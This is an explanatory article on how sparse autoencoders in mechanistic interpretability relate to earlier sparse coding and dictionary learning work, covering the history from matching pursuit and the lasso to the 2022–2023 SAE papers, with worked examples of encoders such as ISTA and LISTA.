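# What mechanistic interpretability repeats from signal processing and matrix factorization

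## Dictionary learning and the three ways a result can be repeated

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that splits the internal states of a larger one into parts that people can describe. An SAE learns a large set of elements and rebuilds data from a few of them at a time. Statisticians, neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers have studied how to do this since the 1990s, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Interpretability researchers took some results from that literature, cited others without using them, and rediscovered others independently.

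### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input, such as a word or an image patch. In many layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron, so the obvious way to interpret an activation is one neuron at a time.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They can infer little about what the network has detected from the fact that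 one of these neurons is active.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and the natural unit of analysis is a direction in activation space.

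In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace the term "superposition" to a 1990 definition by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who called a representation superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. In an image model, they found that the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball is close to the activation for a picture of both. The modern hypothesis adds to Smolensky's purely additive definition the claim that there are more concepts than dimensions.

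Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and gives three words equal probability on the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network gives two words equal probability on every input, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no directions overlap. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features where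 there is no superposition, so an SAE's success does not establish the hypothesis either.

### The factorization, worked by hand

Write x for an activation with d entries. A dictionary D is a set of m direction vectors d₁, …, dₘ, its atoms, and a code z is a list of m weights. The code rebuilds the activation as

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

If the columns of a matrix X are activations and the columns of Z are their codes, then X ≈ DZ. Dictionary learning means finding both D and Z from X alone, with most entries of Z equal to zero. Superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than the data has dimensions (m > d).

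*Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) reports that machine learning researchers used the term "matrix factorization" for what signal-processing researchers called "dictionary learning". Interpretability papers call an atom a "feature direction" and its weight a "feature activation". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the SAE's decomposition as the basic template of classical sparse coding, with a model's activations as the data instead of images or sound.

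A small example shows why sparsity matters. Take two dimensions and three atoms of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Let the data point be x = (3, 4). There are two equations, one per dimension, and three unknown weights, so the solutions form a line. For any number t, the code (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) reconstructs x exactly. Setting t = 0 gives (3, 4, 0), t = 2.5 gives (1.5, 2, 2.5), and t = 10 gives (−3, −4, 10). The reconstruction error is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them. Only t = 5 gives a code with a single non-zero weight, (0, 0, 5). If the data came from one cause at a time, we can read the cause of x from this code.

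Searching for the expansion with the fewest non-zero weights is easy with three atoms but generally impractical with thousands. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that finding the optimal expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A common substitute is to minimize the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm. In the example this sum is 7 − 0.4t for t between 0 and 5 and grows outside that range, so its minimum is again at t = 5. The sum of squared weights would be a poor substitute because its minimum is at t = 2.5, where all three atoms are active.

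*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains the difference between the ℓ1 and squared penalties with an analogy from physics. The ℓ1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so weak weights reach exactly zero. The pull of a squared penalty fades as the weight shrinks, so the weight approaches zero without reaching it.

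Sparsity does not always single out one code. If the data point is moved to (3, 1), which lies along none of the atoms, every exact code needs at least two atoms, and three codes use exactly two: (3, 1, 0), (2.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, −3, 5). Of these, (2.25, 0, 1.25) has the smallest ℓ1 norm, 3.5, but the data give no evidence that it is the true code. A sparse code is only informative if the number of active atoms is small compared with the number of dimensions.

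### Four methods, one equation

Several well-known data analysis methods solve the same factorization problem and differ only in their constraints. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists the constraints for four of them. The last column of the table below applies each constraint to the example with x = (3, 4).

| Method | Constraint on the atoms | Constraint on the codes | Effect on the example |
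|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | none | one weight equals 1, all others 0 | the nearest atom, d₃, stands in for x, with an error of 4 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | perpendicular, of length one | none | only two atoms fit in the plane; with d₁ and d₂ the code is (3, 4) |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative weights | every code with t from 0 to 5 remains possible |
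| Sparse autoencoder | none in this list | a neural network computes them, with at most K non-zero | with K = 1, the best code is (0, 0, 5) |

The rows correspond to tools that interpretability researchers had presented as separate inventions. For example, ACE and CRAFT are both methods for finding visual concepts in image classifiers. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that ACE is k-means on activations and CRAFT is NMF in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, which includes an earlier version of the list. They also measured how the constraints affect reconstruction error and sparsity. On the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error (0.54), followed by NMF (0.57) and k-means (0.66). K-means was the sparsest, with 95% of its weights at zero, compared with 44% for NMF and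 none for PCA. These results are expected, because PCA has the most freedom to fit the data, and k-means has to describe each activation with a single concept even when an image contains several.

Most of the list predates 2023. In a 2014 chapter on image patches, Mairal and colleagues wrote PCA, k-means and NMF as constrained versions of one factorization. The 2023 paper added the SAE and matched the constraints to the interpretability methods. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) repeats the list, crediting previous work, and extends the comparison to supervised methods.

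### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an activation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is a matrix E followed by a simple nonlinearity, and the decoder is the dictionary D itself:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b and c are vectors of constants that training adjusts (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c together to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

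loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Minimizing the squared distance makes the reconstruction more accurate. The other term is the ℓ1 penalty, and λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

An SAE's decoder and loss come from dictionary learning, but its encoder differs from the classical methods. Those methods solve a new optimization problem to find the code for each data point. The encoder is a single learned function that computes the code for any input in a single pass, which statisticians call amortized inference.

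Lengthening the atoms can lower the loss without making the code sparser. If d₃ in the example were ten times as long, (6, 8), the weight it needs and the penalty would both drop from 5 to 0.5, while the reconstruction would stay the same. SAE developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at one. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, who first learned a dictionary from images in 1996, had the same problem. Mairal and colleagues recount that Olshausen and Field's algorithm rescaled the atoms during training, since otherwise the atoms would grow without limit and the penalty would stop working.

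The choice of nonlinearity also matters. Suppose the rows of E are copies of the atoms and b and c are zero. For x = (3, 4), the encoder gives (3, 4, 5) because all three atoms have positive inner products with x, and the reconstruction is (6, 8), which is twice x. Setting each entry of c to −4 reduces the weights on the two wrong atoms to zero but also cuts the weight on the right one from 5 to 1. Later SAEs replace ReLU. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which gives (0, 0, 5) for k = 1. A JumpReLU SAE keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so any threshold between 4 and 5 gives the same result here.

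Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. According to Mairal and colleagues, older work on images typically used 256 atoms for patches of 10 × 10 pixels and somewhat more than 100,000 training patches. The equation is the same, but the SAEs were trained on tens of thousands of times as much data. Their largest dictionary had 256 times as many atoms as dimensions, while the image dictionaries had between two and three times as many.

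### The older field, 1993 to 2006

Signal-processing engineers began with dictionaries they designed by hand, often from wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns of different sizes and positions. The hard part was finding the code. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published a greedy procedure for this called matching pursuit. IEEE's *Matching pursuit algorithms* summarizes it as picking the atom that best matches the signal, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. In the example above, it picks d₃ with weight 5 and finishes after one step.

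The ℓ1 penalty came into wide use through both statistics and signal processing. Robert Tibshirani introduced it in statistics in 1996 as the lasso, a way to build a predictive model from a few variables. Scott Chen and colleagues proposed essentially the same optimization problem for signals and called it basis pursuit. Mairal and colleagues state that Tibshirani and Chen's group worked independently, and that geophysicists had used the ℓ1 norm for this purpose as early as 1973.

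All of these methods take the dictionary as given. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field instead learned it from small patches of natural photographs. They wanted to account for cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and the learned atoms looked like such edges. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) takes up the case of more atoms than dimensions. In their work, a neuron is one of the sparse causes that explain an image. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that interpretability instead treats neurons as the data and looks for the sparse causes that explain them.

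In 2006, Michal Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, which became the field's standard algorithm and alternates between computing codes and improving atoms. Much of the field's theory came the same year from David Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, who developed compressed sensing, the theory of when one can recover a long sparse vector from a short list of measurements. For random measurements, recovery works roughly when k log m is small compared with d, where k is the number of non-zero weights, m the length of the code and d the number of measurements. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, k should be well below 60. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds to this history a 2012 result by Daniel Spielman and colleagues, who gave algorithms that provably recover both the dictionary and the codes under assumptions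 about sparsity.

These theorems do not provide guarantees for SAEs, because the recovery results for codes require atoms that overlap little, and Mairal and colleagues warn that learned dictionaries do not have this property. They conclude that a signal's code may not be unique and should be interpreted with care. They wrote this about image patches in 2014, but it applies equally to a language model's activations.

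### Three grades of repetition

When a later field arrives at something an earlier field already had, three quite different things may have happened.

- Credited borrowing: the later researchers cite the source and use its results.
- Partial borrowing: they cite the source but do not use its relevant results.
- Independent rediscovery: they find the result again without knowing the source.

Four questions decide between them, and the answers can differ for two results in the same paper.

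Names don't reliably show whether two fields are using the same mathematical object. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) identifies JumpReLU as a recent name for hard thresholding, which keeps large coefficients unchanged and sets small ones to zero. Signal-processing engineers used this rule in the 1990s to remove noise from images with wavelets. JumpReLU differs slightly, because it learns a separate threshold for each atom and drops all negative values, but the operation is recognizably the same. With "superposition", the name is the same but the idea has changed. Smolensky used the word in 1990, but his definition doesn't include the claim that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

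A result can be new even when the equation used to get it is old. Nobody in 1996 could have known that the atoms learned from a language model's activations would often have meanings that people can recognize, which is a discovery about language models. Similarly, a theorem about random dictionaries is a different result from a theorem about learned ones.

*Did the later researchers cite the earlier work at the time?* A history written afterwards does not count. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses K-SVD and compressed sensing, but it dates from December 2025, so it is no evidence of what the builders of the first SAEs had read. A missing citation is also limited evidence that researchers didn't know the earlier work, because people leave out things they know. The best cases of independent rediscovery are those that someone close to the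 work vouches for, such as the lasso and basis pursuit. Another such case suggests that the older field evidently repeated its own results too. *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (2014) describes sparse coding, NMF and archetypal analysis (a factorization whose atoms are weighted averages of data points) as independent inventions of about the same time.

Whether a paper used the earlier work is the hardest question to judge, since a paper can cite related work without using it. The 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues is clearly credited borrowing, because it recasts concept extraction as dictionary learning partly to adopt that field's measures of quality, and then applies them. Bricken and colleagues call their problem "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning" and use the classical factorization, which is also credited borrowing.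 Their treatment of the classical algorithms for finding codes is partial borrowing. They cite these algorithms and tried several, but deliberately left them out of the final method, citing doubts about scale and about whether such algorithms are too powerful for the purpose.

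## What the first sparse autoencoder papers took from earlier work

Three papers brought SAEs into mechanistic interpretability, and all three presented them as a form of dictionary learning. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published the first, an interim report titled *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built on that report and had Sharkey as a co-author. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had been working on the same approach and published their paper a month later.

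### What the three papers credited

The Conjecture researchers reasoned that if only a few features are active at a time, sparse coding should be able to find them. They cited Olshausen and Field, along with later papers by Chen, Donoho and their colleagues. They introduced the sparse autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable sparse coding methods, and did not claim to have invented it.

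Their main experiment tested whether an SAE finds the right atoms. They generated artificial activations from 512 known random directions in 256 dimensions, with a few directions active at a time, and trained SAEs on them. They matched each true direction to the most similar learned atom and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was close to its maximum of one over a wide range of penalties, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because they thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms. They concluded that recovering the true features takes "no fancy sparse coding methods", at least on toy data.

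The test was easy because random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.06, and there were only two atoms per dimension. When the researchers moved to a small language model, their diagnostic plots looked so different that they couldn't tell whether the sparse autoencoder had found the right features.

They also pointed to a textbook proof that minimizing the ℓ1 norm can recover sparse combinations of features. As they describe it, the proof is about finding codes, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary's atoms. They cited a 2022 result on autoencoders that recover true features under certain constraints, but not the 2012 theorem by Spielman and colleagues on recovering a dictionary and its codes together.

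Cunningham and colleagues call their task equivalent to "the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning" and cite Olshausen and Field for it. They also use a theoretical result from that field. Qu and colleagues showed in 2019 that one can search for the atoms of a sparse dictionary by looking for directions along which the data have unusually heavy tails, meaning many values near zero and a few very large ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether atoms with heavier-tailed weights were easier to interpret and found only a slight relationship, with correlations of about 0.2.

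All three papers credit the core idea to earlier work. Bricken and colleagues do so most explicitly, writing that their decomposition is "not new" and "just a linear matrix factorization". They also thank Bruno Olshausen for comments on a draft.

### Sparse coding of language before 2022

The neuroscience and signal-processing papers were about images and sounds, but other researchers had already applied sparse coding to language, starting with word vectors, also called embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Unlike an activation in a language model, it is the same in every sentence.

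In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues replaced the vectors in four sets of word embeddings with sparse codes 10 to 20 times as long. Each 300-number vector from GloVe, a widely used set, became 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. They used a squared reconstruction error and an ℓ1 penalty, as the SAE papers later did, but optimized each word's code directly instead of training an encoder. The codes were more useful than the original vectors, raising the average score on seven benchmark tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, from 71.0 to 75.2.

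They also tested whether people could make sense of individual dimensions. A judge saw five words, four of which ranked highest on one dimension, and had to pick out the fifth. In one example the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the odd one out was "identity". Three judges each did 100 of these puzzles for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse codes, with an average accuracy of 57% on the vectors and 71% on the codes.

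Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what a word vector represents when the word has several meanings. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They answered that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, match) + …

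They derived this from a simple model of text, in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Some passages containing "tie" are about clothes and others are about sport, so the average for "tie" combines the clothes average and the sport average, weighted by how common each sense is. If three quarters of the uses are about clothes, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

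To test the formula, they merged randomly chosen pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and compared the merged words' vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

The senses can't be found from the formula alone, because one vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore used sparse coding to find about 2,000 atoms shared across the whole vocabulary. An atom for clothing has to help rebuild the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", so it corresponds to a meaning those words share.

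*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" within its embedding, six years before Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) applied the term to neural networks. The mathematics is similar, but the explanations differ. In the 2016 account, the senses are added together because one word occurs in several kinds of context, which would happen however many dimensions were available. In the 2022 account, features overlap because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

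The closest precedent for the architecture is SPINE, a 2018 method by Subramanian and colleagues. According to Bricken and colleagues, it used a sparse autoencoder to find linear factors in word embeddings. Researchers had therefore applied SAEs to language data four years before the Conjecture report.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, moved from word vectors to the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model with 768-dimensional activations, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They computed the codes with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for ℓ1 problems, and allowed only non-negative weights. They wrote that such dictionaries typically have more atoms than dimensions, although Bricken and colleagues later described this one as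 undercomplete.

A shared dictionary made it possible to follow an atom through the network. In the input layer, one atom responded to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest responses were all to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier given only the weight of this atom could distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3.

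Other atoms responded to more abstract patterns, some of them unexpected. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layers 4 and 6, none of its 200 strongest responses fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also varied the input to check their interpretations. One atom seemed to detect strings of adjectives and had a weight of 9.5 on one of its strongest examples. The weight was 9.2 after they swapped in different adjectives, 5.3 after they masked most of the adjectives, and zero for an unrelated sentence. This is good evidence about what activates the atom, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses it, because the researchers never changed the activations directly.

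### Which precedents the SAE papers cited

The Conjecture report cites none of these four works. Cunningham and colleagues cite only Yun and colleagues, whose approach they call similar to their own, and write that a "limited number of previous works" had learned such dictionaries in pretrained models. That is a fair description of work on whole language models, but it leaves out the work on word vectors, even though Yun and colleagues cite both Faruqui's and Arora's papers in their introduction. Bricken and colleagues cite all four, and credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Bricken's team was still exploring several approaches.

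Within a year of the first report, SAE papers had cited nearly all of the relevant earlier work but had compared SAEs with only some of it. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE with PCA, random directions, the model's own coordinates, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. Bricken and colleagues mainly compared theirs with neurons. Neither paper compared an SAE with the method of Yun and colleagues on the same activations, so we can't tell from them how much the SAE improved on what was already available in 2021.

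### Why Bricken and colleagues set the classical algorithms aside

Bricken and colleagues say little about their trials of the classical algorithms. In their list of contributions, they mention experiments with traditional dictionary learning on toy problems and on small models of handwritten digits. They refer to "significant issues with overfitting" in the introduction, but they report no measurements. They base their choice of the SAE on the two doubts mentioned earlier, that the classical algorithms may not scale and that they may be "too strong", meaning that they might recover features the model itself cannot access.

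The first reason is plausible at the scale they were aiming for. Yun and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps with 200 vectors each, about 40 million in total, which took two days on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 8 billion activations used by Bricken and colleagues would take about 400 days. The comparison is rough because training time also depends on the hardware and the size of the dictionary, and researchers later scaled up K-SVD. The reason is also weaker for the other 2023 paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations. The older method had already handled about that many, although their SAEs needed less than an hour on a more powerful card.

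The second reason deserves more attention because it would apply no matter how fast the classical algorithms became. The dictionary from the previous section shows how a method can be too strong. Its third atom is a combination of the other two, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Suppose each activation can be any positive multiple of exactly one atom. A solver that looks for the sparsest code will always identify the right atom.

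No single ReLU neuron can respond to d₃ but not to d₁ or d₂. To output zero for d₁ and d₂ at every strength, a neuron with weights w must have w·d₁ ≤ 0 and w·d₂ ≤ 0. But then w·d₃ = 0.6(w·d₁) + 0.8(w·d₂) ≤ 0, so the neuron also outputs zero for d₃, whatever its threshold. An interpreter who used the solver would correctly conclude that the activation contains the information that d₃ is present, but would be wrong to infer that some neuron in the next layer responds specifically to d₃.

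A strong method can mislead, but so can a weak one, by missing features that a network could use. In this example, two layers are enough to detect d₃. The first layer can compute |4x₁ − 3x₂|, which is zero only along d₃. A neuron in the second can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − |4x₁ − 3x₂|), which is positive for d₃ and zero for the other atoms. A deep network could therefore use this feature even though an SAE with a one-layer encoder couldn't isolate it.

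Bricken and colleagues support their worry by noting that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and that a neural network is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem. But the classical algorithms aren't either. As Bricken and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper, these algorithms use a greedy search or solve an easier version of the problem. Bricken and colleagues also argue that an SAE should be about as powerful as a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each neuron, because it resembles them. This makes sense for a deep model, where another MLP layer processes the result. But the model they studied has only one layer, and it computes its predictions from the decomposed activations with an almost linear map. The SAE's encoder, with its ReLU, is therefore arguably already more powerful than the part of the model that uses those activations.

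A weak method can also find atoms that the model doesn't use. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the atoms responded to a single token (a word or piece of a word), such as "span" or "file". In an automated test, a language model described each atom and then used the description to predict how strongly the atom would respond. Atoms from the shuffled model had a higher median score on this test than those from the real one, though human scoring favoured the real model. In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey wrote that SAEs find directions that are separable in the activations but probably not the ones that matter most to the network's function.

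The atoms' effect on the model's output did distinguish the real model from the shuffled one. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model an atom's description and asked which tokens the atom should make more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the real model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. This kind of check works for atoms from any algorithm, so it is a better safeguard than choosing a weak encoder. The effect has to match the description, though, because removing d₃ from an activation would disturb every neuron that reads either coordinate, even if none responds to d₃ in particular.

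The worry about strength is therefore reasonable, but neither 2023 paper reports a test of it. Testing it would mean learning one dictionary with a classical solver and another with an SAE, then checking whether more of the solver's atoms than the SAE's lack a matching effect on the model.

### What was new in 2023

Earlier work on language had mostly focused on what makes an atom active. The 2023 papers also changed the activations inside a running model and observed the effect on its output. SAE training uses only the activations, not what the model does with them, so these experiments provide independent evidence about the atoms.

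Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They first ran the model on a version with a different name, such as "Vanessa", and saved the codes. Then they ran it on the original sentence and changed the weights of selected atoms to the saved values:

x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the saved weight of atom j, zⱼ is its original weight, and the sum runs over the selected atoms. The rest of the model then continued from x′. The researchers added atoms to the selection one at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. The SAE needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the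 sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so even changing all their atoms left the predictions further from those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

Bricken and colleagues intervened on single atoms by changing their weights. One atom responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active. Setting its weight to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the atom at its maximum weight, the model generated text that fitted their interpretation of the atom. No neuron in the layer was equivalent to this atom, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

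Both papers also measured how much of the model's behaviour a dictionary misses, by replacing activations with their reconstructions. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 4,096 atoms preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and one of 131,072 atoms preserved 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a 70-million-parameter model, which raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a considerable loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

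People had already judged the atoms of word vectors in 2015, using word puzzles that included only the top-ranked words for each dimension. A neuron with several meanings can look as though it has one if we see only its strongest responses, so Bricken and colleagues set a stricter test in 2023 by sampling examples from weak to strong activity. One team member rated 162 atoms and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median rating was 12 for the atoms and 0 for the neurons. A weakness of the 2023 test is that it relied on a single rater from the research team, while the 2015 study had three judges.

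Cunningham and colleagues used automated scores to compare methods across layers. In the early layers, the SAE's atoms scored far above those of every alternative. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain this decline, because it describes an atom by the text that activates it, and atoms in late layers are often easier to understand from the words they cause the model to predict.

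## Finding which features are active: matching pursuit, iterative thresholding and the one-pass encoder

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder. To see what they gave up, suppose we already know the dictionary D and only need the code of a new activation x. Signal-processing researchers had algorithms for this problem by the 1990s, and later proved conditions under which these algorithms find the right code.

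### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with all weights at zero and a residual r equal to x, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of r with every atom.
2. Pick the atom dⱼ with the largest inner product in absolute value, and add that inner product to its weight.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution: r ← r − ⟨r, dⱼ⟩dⱼ.

It stops when it has used k atoms or when the residual is small enough.

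For the point x = (3, 1) and the earlier dictionary, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the inner products are 3, 1 and 2.6. Matching pursuit therefore picks d₁ with weight 3, which leaves the residual (0, 1). The inner products with the residual are 0, 1 and 0.8, so it picks d₂ with weight 1 and finishes with the code (3, 1, 0). Minimizing the ℓ1 norm gave a different code for this point, (2.25, 0, 1.25).

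Without the subtraction in step 3, the method would only list each feature's similarity to x. The score of d₃ fell from 2.6 to 0.8 because most of its match with x came from its overlap with d₁. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with grass that could be wet from either rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, and once rain explains the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely.

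Explaining away matters most when atoms are similar. Suppose atoms a and b have cosine similarity 0.95, atom c is perpendicular to both, and x = 10a + 5c. The inner products with x are 10 for a, 9.5 for b and 5 for c. If we keep the two largest, we get a and b and miss c. Matching pursuit picks a, subtracts 10a, and is left with 5c, so it picks c next.

The procedure is also fast. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms in advance, so each step only updates a list of scores. They report less than a millisecond per activation even for large dictionaries. A more thorough variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits the weights of all the chosen atoms after every pick.

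### Iterative soft thresholding

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) adjusts all the weights at once. It minimizes ½‖x − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, by repeating

z ← h(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L).

The term inside the brackets moves the code to reduce the reconstruction error. The function h is soft thresholding, which moves every weight towards zero by α/L and sets any weight smaller than α/L in magnitude to exactly zero. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, or the steps can overshoot.

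For x = (3, 4), α = 1 and L = 2, the first step gives the code (1, 1.5, 2), with all three atoms active. The second gives (0.9, 1.45, 2.1) and the third (0.82, 1.385, 2.2). The weight on d₃ grows slowly while the other two shrink. The weight on d₁ is zero after 17 steps and the weight on d₂ is zero after 21. The code then converges to (0, 0, 4). The algorithm has found the right atom, but its weight is 4 instead of 5 because the ℓ1 penalty biases weights downwards.

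Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, write the same update in a form that shows how it relates to an SAE:

z ← h(Wx + Sz), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L.

They call S the mutual inhibition matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are the negated overlaps between atoms, so an active atom lowers the weights of atoms that resemble it. In the example, each unit of weight on d₃ lowers the input to d₁ by 0.3 and to d₂ by 0.4.

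At the first step z is zero, so Sz vanishes and leaves h(Wx). If we allow only non-negative weights, this equals ReLU(Wx − α/L), which is the SAE encoder from the first section with E = W, c = −α/L and b = 0. The encoder of a ReLU SAE therefore has the same form as the first step of ISTA, but the SAE runs no further steps. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) makes the same comparison and likens the encoder of a Top-k SAE to a learned hard-thresholding step.

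An SAE has one advantage over a single step of ISTA, because training can choose any E and c, while ISTA computes them from the dictionary. Researchers were already studying how far a learned first step can make up for the missing later ones before 2010.

### LISTA

Computer vision researchers wanted to use sparse codes to recognize objects but found the optimization too slow. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun instead trained an encoder to predict the codes in one pass, in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2010, written in 2008). Gregor and LeCun considered the encoder's predictions crude and proposed LISTA (learned ISTA), which runs the ISTA update for a small fixed number of steps but learns W, S and the thresholds from data.

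They tested it on 10 × 10 pixel image patches. They first learned a dictionary and computed the optimal code of each patch with a slow, exact method, then trained each encoder to reproduce those codes. The table gives the squared error between the predicted and optimal codes.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, tanh nonlinearity (the 2008 design) | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One layer, soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
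| LISTA, 1 refinement | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 refinements | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 refinements | 0.52 | 1.62 |
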